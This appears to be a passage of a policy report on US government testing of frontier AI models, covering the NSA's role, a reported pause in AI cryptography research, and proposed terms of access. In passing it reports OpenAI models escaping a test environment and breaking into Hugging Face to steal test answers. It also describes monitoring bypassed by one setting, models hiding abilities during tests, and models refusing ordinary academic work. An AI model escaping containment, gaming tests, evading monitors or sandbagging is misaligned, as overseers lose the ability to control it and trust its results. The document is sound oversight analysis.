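| Legal basis for access | Agreement | Voluntary framework | Agreement | AI Act |
| Who leads | Civilian standards body | NSA director designates models; several agencies review them | Civilian institute | Civilian regulator |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before and after release | Mainly once the model is on the EU market |
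| Penalty for refusing | None | None in the order | None | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order; export controls exist separately | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model |

A company that sells in all three places may therefore face an agency that asks for its model early and in secret, an institute that asks for it by agreement, and a regulator that can require it later under published rules.

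## Which of the old grievances does government model testing revive?

Government model testing revives the complaint that an agency with a dual mission judges other people's work in secret. In December 2026 it also revived a complaint from the 1970s, that the NSA wants to control what cryptographers may study. The fear of a backdoor applies less, because a developer builds its own model and can watch how testers use it. Companies decide whether officials get access, so researchers' distrust can affect testing only indirectly.

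### How researchers can affect a company's decision

Employees can press their employer to refuse, as Google's staff did successfully in 2018 and unsuccessfully in 2026. Their April 2026 letter was not about testing, but it asked Google to turn down all classified work, which would have included classified tests. Staff who test models may have more leverage, because a laboratory may have only a few people who can judge whether a model has found a real weakness in a cipher.

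Testing bodies also have to recruit people the laboratories want. If an experienced tester costs $300,000 a year with overheads, CAISI's whole $10 million budget would pay for about 33, so ten good candidates turning it down would leave a large gap. The NSA would hardly notice ten refusals, since tens of thousands of people work in its headquarters compound (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios). The reported order to stop publishing CAISI's findings would put off academics in particular, since a researcher who publishes nothing for two years may struggle to return to a university. There seem to be no public figures for applications to CAISI, so it's hard to tell whether this has happened.

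Outside evaluators depend on a reputation for independence, and a joint test that neither side may publish does little to build one. They can also tell CAISI they are too busy, and nobody would record that as a protest. If the work required a security clearance, most non-citizens could not take part even if they trusted the government.

Candour is the hardest of these to observe. A company can grant access and still leave out what its own researchers have learned, and officials can't rediscover it all in 30 days. Researchers also influence what the government learns when they choose which abilities to test for and how fully to write up the results. A researcher who expects an honest report to stop their project has a reason to test less thoroughly, and the government would then receive reassuring reports without knowing why. The laboratories' dealings with the NSA over cryptography are an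 early test of candour, because the companies volunteered something alarming and the government acted on it.

### What the laboratories told the NSA

Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei writes that they had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The June executive order did not require them to report this.

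The administration asked three companies to pause their AI cryptography work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that all three did, at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google's cryptography research had more or less stopped in November. Anthropic still published new cryptography results on 30 November, so either it had done the work earlier or the pause was narrower than the sources suggested.

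Those results concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers soon concluded that the attack was not practical. Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA revealed that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries, which affected encryption already in use. Outside researchers could not check these discoveries because neither the government nor the companies named the affected systems.

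The official messages were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares an NSA notice, which called the discoveries "a significant threat", with a statement the agency issued the same day with two other government offices, which found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true of a weakness that is serious but needs years of further work to exploit. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the rumours that spread in the absence of a clear message, including fears that attackers would soon be able to get into banks. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply. In *The world is not ending*, an official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that "people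 don't need to hoard food".

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic tried to calm things down with a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them, and that they had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. They added that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used encryption.

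The statement doesn't mention a pause. It defends testing models for code-breaking ability on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time, and it notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting rules and had shown them to the companies. Each has a rough precedent.

| Reported proposal | Closest precedent | Main difference |
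|---|---|---|
| Security clearances for sensitive cryptography work | Secrecy orders on two inventions, 1977–78 | Would decide in advance who may do the research |
| The NSA sees significant findings first | Voluntary review of papers in the 1980s | Authors could ignore the NSA's advice, and it is unclear whether companies could |
| Limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption | Export controls on encryption products | Would restrict a research tool |

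Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Theoretical science has rarely required security clearances. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, and says the NSA's legal authority for it is unclear.

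The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions. On 8 December it disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). This does not fully answer the reports, because an agency could ask for a halt in one narrow field without slowing AI as a whole. Several news organisations had reported the request, and Sam Altman of OpenAI talked as though the government had taken charge. He told a podcast that who sees such research, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". There probably was a request, but it is much less certain how firm it was or what would have happened to a company that ignored it.

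### Cryptographers respond

Some cryptographers were pleased with the NSA. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Eli Ben-Sasson (2026), who has worked in the field for nearly 30 years, treated the agency's warning as overdue publicity for something he had been saying for months. He was writing about the call to adopt new encryption, not the reported pause.

Shafi Goldwasser of MIT, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted part of the government's case. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and thought researchers should take care when disclosing flaws that people need time to fix. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have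 tried to break it and failed, and Goldwasser doubted that anyone could keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic politely expressed public disagreement with the NSA by citing her argument in their joint statement.

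Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that estimate holds for cryptography and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

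The angriest response came from Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) agrees that the safety concerns are legitimate. But colleagues had told him that AI models were refusing to help with ordinary academic work that they would have done a few weeks earlier. He fears that these refusals could give the NSA the control over independent research that it has sought at various times for half a century: "The NSA could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot".

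Grubbs doesn't count the refusals. They came from the companies' safeguards, and an AI company has its own reasons not to help people break encryption. It isn't clear how much the NSA had to do with them. Still, his comparison with the crypto wars identifies a real change. In 1977 the government would have had to take Martin Hellman to court to stop him from presenting a paper. Now a cryptographer who needs a commercial model for the work can lose access when a company changes a setting, and there may be no official decision to challenge.

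Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, draws a different comparison, with the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG. It fits less well because in both of those cases the government promoted a design that gave it a way in. In December the flaws were in mathematics that people already relied on, and the NSA was telling them to stop.

None of these people said they would stop working with the government, and the episode is too recent to show whether anyone has.

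### An examiner that also wants the tools

After Dual_EC_DRBG, cryptographers learned to ask what an agency with a dual mission could gain from the systems it judges, and that is a reasonable question about model testing too. A directive that accompanied the June executive order told intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay, according to DiMolfetta. The NSA therefore has to decide whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, while also having reason to want models that are. If it finds a new ability in a model, it might prefer to use that ability without telling the developer.

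The testing agency has little opportunity to plant a weakness, because the laboratory builds the model and testing a copy doesn't change the version the public uses. With the random-number generator, the NSA chose the points, and companies that wanted certified products had to accept them.

As long as the model runs on the company's own service, developers can also monitor the testers and close their account. Users of NIST standards had no similar control over the NSA.

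Closing the account could hurt the company, though. Cutting off NSA testers mid-evaluation would give officials a real example of what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic, that a supplier would disable its model during an operation.

### A test outsiders can't check

Christopher Koopman objected that the NSA would label models using a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest", as quoted by Breaking Defense. Cryptographers had made a similar complaint about the lookup tables in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and later about the ciphers Simon and Speck. They were wrong to suspect the DES tables, so secrecy isn't proof of bad faith. The NSA also has a better reason for secrecy this time, because a published hacking benchmark could help attackers.

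Secret judgments about ciphers and AI models put different people at risk. A weak cipher would have exposed banks for years without their knowing. If the NSA wrongly labels a harmless model dangerous, the developer may face an inconvenient delay, but it will know about the problem and can run its own hacking tests and argue with the agency privately. Passing a dangerous model is more like approving a weak cipher, because the public bears the risk and outside researchers can't examine the test that missed the danger.

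The secrecy may cover decisions as well as the benchmark. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, in what he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he doesn't name. They may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose delays became public in June. If there are others, researchers have less chance to object than they did in the 1970s. Protests got George Davida's secrecy order withdrawn in 1978 because people knew it existed.

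### Sanctions from the government that runs the tests

Scientists with ties to China became afraid of disclosure forms because what they told a funder could reach a prosecutor. A laboratory that shows its models to the government faces a similar problem, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came after officials found that it had similar abilities. Officials would answer that testing is supposed to lead to such limits, and they have a point, since a test that could never delay a release would protect nobody.

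The resemblance to the China Initiative is otherwise weak for companies. Franklin Tao spent almost five years clearing his name, while Anthropic obtained a court order within a month of its exclusion. The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for anything a test had found. A company can reasonably conclude that letting officials test its models is safer than arguing with them about weapons.

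Individual employees, especially those from abroad, may be more exposed. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and under the reported rules they would have to seek exemptions or keep key research for American staff. Nobody would have accused the excluded employees of anything, but like the scientists who dropped Chinese co-authors after 2018, they would have a reason to choose a safer subject or an employer in another country. The scheme also depends on candour, yet employees who reported a discovery could lose the right to work on it.

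### Findings that help attackers too

An agency that learns of a weakness first can get it fixed or exploit it. If the NSA saw every significant AI discovery in code-breaking before anyone else, it would face that choice regularly, and researchers remember that it apparently chose to exploit the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG.

In December the NSA at least partly favoured defence. It urged operators of national security systems to change their encryption at once, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data. A public warning also prompts foreign governments to upgrade, so the NSA loses intelligence. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies had anticipated. But the laboratories had been talking to the government since the summer, and outsiders can't tell what the agency did with its knowledge in the meantime. It may have been checking the results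 and preparing a warning that wouldn't help attackers.

Keeping such a discovery exclusive is harder than it was in 2006. The backdoor worked only for whoever held the secret number, but the weaknesses reported in 2026 are in the mathematics, so anyone with a good enough model might find them. OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries separately, though it isn't clear from their statement whether they found the same flaws. If five other groups each had an independent 10% chance of finding a particular weakness within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 41% (1 − 0.9^5). An agency has less reason to keep a weakness secret if it expects others to find it.

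The laboratories know about the weaknesses too, and could in principle publish a warning if the agency did nothing, whereas in 2006 the NSA didn't need anyone else to stay silent. But the companies now decide with officials what to reveal, so outside cryptographers have to trust both. By contrast, the cryptographers who judged Anthropic's lattice attack impractical needed only to read the papers.

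### The case for the NSA

Someone has to examine these models, and VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best ones and handle an encryption emergency. CAISI's budget makes this hard to dispute. Unlike any outside evaluator, the NSA also knows which codes hostile governments are trying to break and which American systems still depend on old ones. A cryptographer without that knowledge can identify a weakness but may have no idea how much damage it would do.

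The agency has been well ahead of outsiders before, as with the attack that the Data Encryption Standard turned out to resist. VandeHei thinks the 2026 cooperation was "smart, proactive thinking", and the companies he spoke to welcomed the agency's guidelines on changing encryption.

NIST's cryptographers deferred to the NSA for similar reasons, however, and approved the backdoored generator. The agency's superior knowledge is therefore a good reason to involve it in testing, but not to let it test alone. The laboratories briefed CAISI as well as the NSA in 2026, which is some improvement, but CAISI is a small civilian body, reportedly under orders not to publish, and can't do much to reassure outsiders.

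### More than 1,200 employees ask for help

Staff at the AI laboratories have also asked the government to do more. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other leading laboratories signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

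The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later. They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They had a recent reason to worry, since OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted a neutral body to hold them all to the same rules, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals.

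The statement came within weeks of the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so they had evidently not turned these employees against government involvement in general. But signing was easy, particularly with senior executives on the list, and it tells us little about whether a signatory would hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Many signatories may also have objected to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, since a person can want the government to restrain every company and still distrust one of its agencies.

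The reported pause in cryptography research gave them part of what they had asked for. It applied to three competitors at about the same time, so none gained much by complying more slowly. But it was private and apparently covered only American companies, and no neutral body could confirm that the work had stopped.

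## Which terms of access would keep researchers cooperating?

Few critics of the June executive order want officials to stop testing AI models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable but asks for rules instead of official discretion. Most other proposals also concern the terms of testing. Nobody has tried them all together, so the evidence for each comes from the older disputes and a few recent pilots.

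### A civilian tester

The best argument for giving the tests to a body that doesn't collect intelligence is that cryptographers returned to NIST after 2013 but kept resisting the NSA. In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill that would write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the centre in NIST, let developers volunteer for classified or unclassified tests, and give the director no regulatory power.

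The separation is only partial, because the centre would have to consult the intelligence agencies and nothing in the text stops it from passing them what companies hand over. Some sharing makes sense. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October. An aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outsiders might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Under that division, code-breaking would presumably stay with the NSA, so cryptographers, who have the oldest grievance, would gain least.

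A civilian tester also needs money and staff. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current budget. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also let the centre hire only 15 experts outside the normal civil-service pay rules. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes as a remedy a government-funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff. The closest precedent for a civilian lead is the contest for the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST ran with the NSA as an adviser.

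### Public rules, secret test questions

Developers can't see the threshold for a covered model, and most can't see the framework. De Mooy would keep the technical tests secret and publish much of the rest. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. Officials published bit lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. H.R. 9363 would similarly give the centre 180 days to publish a definition of the systems it covers.

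De Mooy also wants a maximum length for reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority, and the public would get yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that NIST should publish the criteria for "trusted partners". About 100 organisations had early access by August, according to De Mooy, and officials had not published how they chose them.

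Publishing a threshold doesn't make it a good one. American companies knew about the 40-bit limit on exported encryption and fought it for years. A published threshold is also easier to evade. If it depends on how much computing power went into training, a developer can stay just under it and then improve the model with methods that need less computing power. De Mooy would therefore use such a threshold only to select models for closer review.

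### Requests in writing

A written request would have settled whether the NSA asked for a pause in cryptography research and whether the companies were free to refuse. NIST now accepts contributions to its standards only in writing, a reform it made after the backdoored random number generator. Applying the same rule to model testing would create a record of who asked for what and under which legal power.

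H.R. 9363 would partly address this by requiring a yearly report to Congress that covers the centre's consultations with other agencies, including the intelligence agencies. De Mooy wants a public log of waivers and extensions, and a duty to tell an inspector general or Congress if an agency stops reporting.

Keeping records takes time. A log of everything the NSA wanted to know about each model would also interest foreign spies, so the agency would have to classify most of it. Officials could still get around the rule by phoning, but a company that received an unwritten demand could ask for it in writing, which is easier for a nervous supplier than refusing.

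### Limits on what officials do with the results

H.R. 9363 is meant to spare companies the fear of disclosure that scientists felt under the China Initiative. Officials could not publish what a company gave the centre without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. A laboratory could then report an alarming result without supplying evidence that could be used to penalise it.

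Under that protection, the government might be unable to act on a company's own data showing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The protection may also be too narrow, because excluding a supplier from military contracts, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, arguably isn't regulation. The bill would also exempt the shared information from freedom-of-information requests, which would make outside scrutiny even harder.

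The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, handles emergencies better. Private auditors would examine the largest developers twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the auditors could refer violations to the attorney general and would have to do so if a catastrophe was imminent.

Testers may also learn of flaws in other companies' software, because a model that is good at hacking will find them. H.R. 9363 sets no deadline for telling the software's maker. The government handles flaws that its agencies find through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. Officials from several agencies weigh the value of exploiting a flaw against the danger of leaving it unfixed. But the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with outside partners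 can keep a flaw out of the normal procedure, possibly including one an AI company reported in confidence. A stricter rule could require officials to tell the maker within a week unless someone outside the intelligence agencies approved a delay with an end date. The rule would deliberately deprive the NSA of some useful flaws, and that would be its main drawback.

### Protection from retaliation

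Anthropic could afford to sue when the Pentagon excluded it, but two courts disagreed about whether the government had punished it for speaking out. The written reasons and appeals that De Mooy proposes would give a smaller company a cheaper remedy. A reviewer could ask, for example, why the Pentagon kept using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes. Such reviews would be difficult because a customer must be free to drop a supplier for ordinary reasons, and officials can usually give such a reason.

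*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers give outside evaluators a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith work within an agreed scope. The Great American AI Act would go further. According to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they have audited, though they could lose their licence for failures of independence. Immunity would attract auditors but might also make them less careful.

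Staff would get national whistleblower protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). These would help an employee who wants to report a company to the government, but would do little for one who fears the government, as researchers did in most of the earlier cases.

### Researchers from abroad

The proposals are weakest on visas and clearances. H.R. 9363 does not address either. Warner's bill would remove any member of its risk board who could not get a security clearance, which in practice excludes nearly all non-citizens. Another Senate bill, S. 3952, has research-security rules for temporary fellows at the civilian tester, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). These rules protect the government from researchers, and the risk is real because some foreign governments recruit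 scientists as spies.

Researchers need to know before they start which tasks require a clearance, and whether officials could later classify the researchers' work and bar them from it. They also need an assurance that an honest mistake in a test report will not count against them in a visa decision. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in 2022, when it said that correcting an earlier omission would count in a scientist's favour. But a promise from the Commerce Department does not bind the State Department, which can revoke a visa without a court hearing, so the assurance would do little unless a law covered both departments. Keeping as much testing as possible unclassified would help sooner, and NIST already hosts foreign guest researchers for unclassified work.

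The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that foreign companies may face objections from their home governments if they submit models to an American signals intelligence agency.

### A second examiner

The executive order lets the NSA director help set the threshold for a covered model and then decide which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in outside assessors from research centres that the government funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience of classified work, and they don't depend on funding from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that another stage takes time and money, but thinks existing contracts would keep the cost manageable.

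These centres could catch the NSA's technical errors, which NIST's four cryptographers failed to do in 2006. They would be less reassuring to anyone who distrusts the Pentagon, because they depend on it. Investigators also used a subpoena to get data from the Software Engineering Institute's research on the Tor network.

Evaluators with no government sponsor have begun working inside the laboratories. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit exposed several unknown weaknesses. For instance, changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They could not question the model involved,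 and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from their report. The two visits show that companies will let outsiders in, but not whether a company would let them check a government verdict.

An allied institute could do that with more authority. H.R. 9363 would let the centre share information with its counterparts abroad. This would settle a question the unpublished framework leaves open.

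### What a tester can copy

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators work on the developer's premises, using company laptops that log their activity, with restrictions on taking copies out of the building. They note that evaluators who visit several companies may still unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Waiting periods before an evaluator joins a competitor reduce this risk but make recruitment harder.

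These controls suit outside evaluators better than they suit the NSA, which doesn't want a company to log its secret questions. Warner's bill would avoid this by giving the agency the weights, but the access clause sets no deadline for deleting them. The executive order leaves such details to negotiation. As a compromise, the agency might run the model on a sealed computer that the company helps to wipe afterwards. Once the company had watched the wipe, it would no longer have to trust the agency about copies, though it could never fully rule out an earlier theft.

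### Would openness help people cheat?

The case for secrecy is strong. A hacking benchmark shows which attacks the NSA considers dangerous and knows how to recognise, so a foreign service could use it to work out what the agency has missed. A developer that knew the pass mark could train its model to score just below it. Models can also hide dangerous abilities during tests, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite, and publishing the questions would make that easier. Thieves could learn which model to steal even from a bare notice that officials had restricted it. Officials who keep something secret can still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

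Critics sometimes compare model testing with drug approval because drug regulators publish criteria and leave records that outsiders can examine. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* makes this comparison. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike diseases, hackers can study the criteria.

All this justifies hiding the questions and the exact pass mark. It hardly applies to deadlines, appeals, the choice of trusted partners or limits on the use of results, which are the terms that matter most to people deciding whether to cooperate. Officials could also publish a few sample questions and hide the rest. If a model scored 90% on the samples and 40% on similar hidden questions, officials would have good reason to suspect that its developer had trained it on the samples.

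### Could a law replace trust?

Inspection in other dangerous industries doesn't depend on companies' consent or their staff's trust. American slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. A law binds every competitor, so a company gains nothing by refusing, and it can't threaten to leave when the testing becomes uncomfortable. A law can also set public criteria and allow appeals.

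NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the executive order rules out licensing but builds the benchmark that a compulsory system would need. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage (PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*).

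A law can compel a company to hand over weights and documents and to admit inspectors, but it can't make an engineer volunteer a concern or a good researcher apply to CAISI. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive conversations out of their sight.

Aviation regulators also had to offer better terms to get cooperation, despite their legal power over pilots. In the 1970s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

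This reply is only moderately strong, though. Laws can punish false statements, and higher salaries can attract recruits who feel no special trust. Skilled testers who hold the weights can find a lot without help. The laboratories volunteered their findings in 2026 under terms that gave them very little protection, so good terms can't be essential to candour, although outsiders can't tell what the companies left out. A law would work better with trust, but that is no reason to keep access voluntary, since Congress could write most of these terms into the law.

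### One model under two sets of terms

Suppose an engineer at a laboratory, who is in the country on a work visa, has built special tools for the laboratory's newly finished model. The model breaks into a water company's control software in 30 of 100 attempts with the tools and 1 of 100 without them. It exploits a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.

| Stage | Terms like those of 2026 | Terms combining the proposals |
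|---|---|---|
| Handover | The lawyers, worried about export controls, send the model and answer questions | The laboratory sends the model and the tools, because use of the results is limited |
| Chance that 50 test attempts all fail | About 60% (0.99^50) | Practically zero (0.7^50) |
| The flaw, if testers find it | The NSA may keep it or disclose it | The maker hears within a week unless an official approves a dated delay |
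| The engineer | Could lose access to the work if officials classify it | Knew beforehand which work needs a clearance |
| Day 30 | No published rule | Release, unless officials invoke a legal power and give reasons |

Under the first set of terms, testers will probably pass a dangerous model, and attackers with months to work may build similar tools. This result assumes that better terms would change what the lawyers allow. A frank laboratory would send the tools under either set of terms, and a secretive one might withhold them even under the better ones.

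After a danger is found, the two sides may disagree about how serious the flaw is, and the Brennan Center notes that fixes take time to roll out even when they agree. If the maker needs 45 days to write a repair and get it installed, the 30-day release rule would make the model public 15 days too early. Under the second set of terms, officials could propose giving the model only to water companies and other defenders until the repair was in place. The laboratory would probably agree. If it refused, officials would need a legal power to stop the release, and they would have to show that an attack on a water system could meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.
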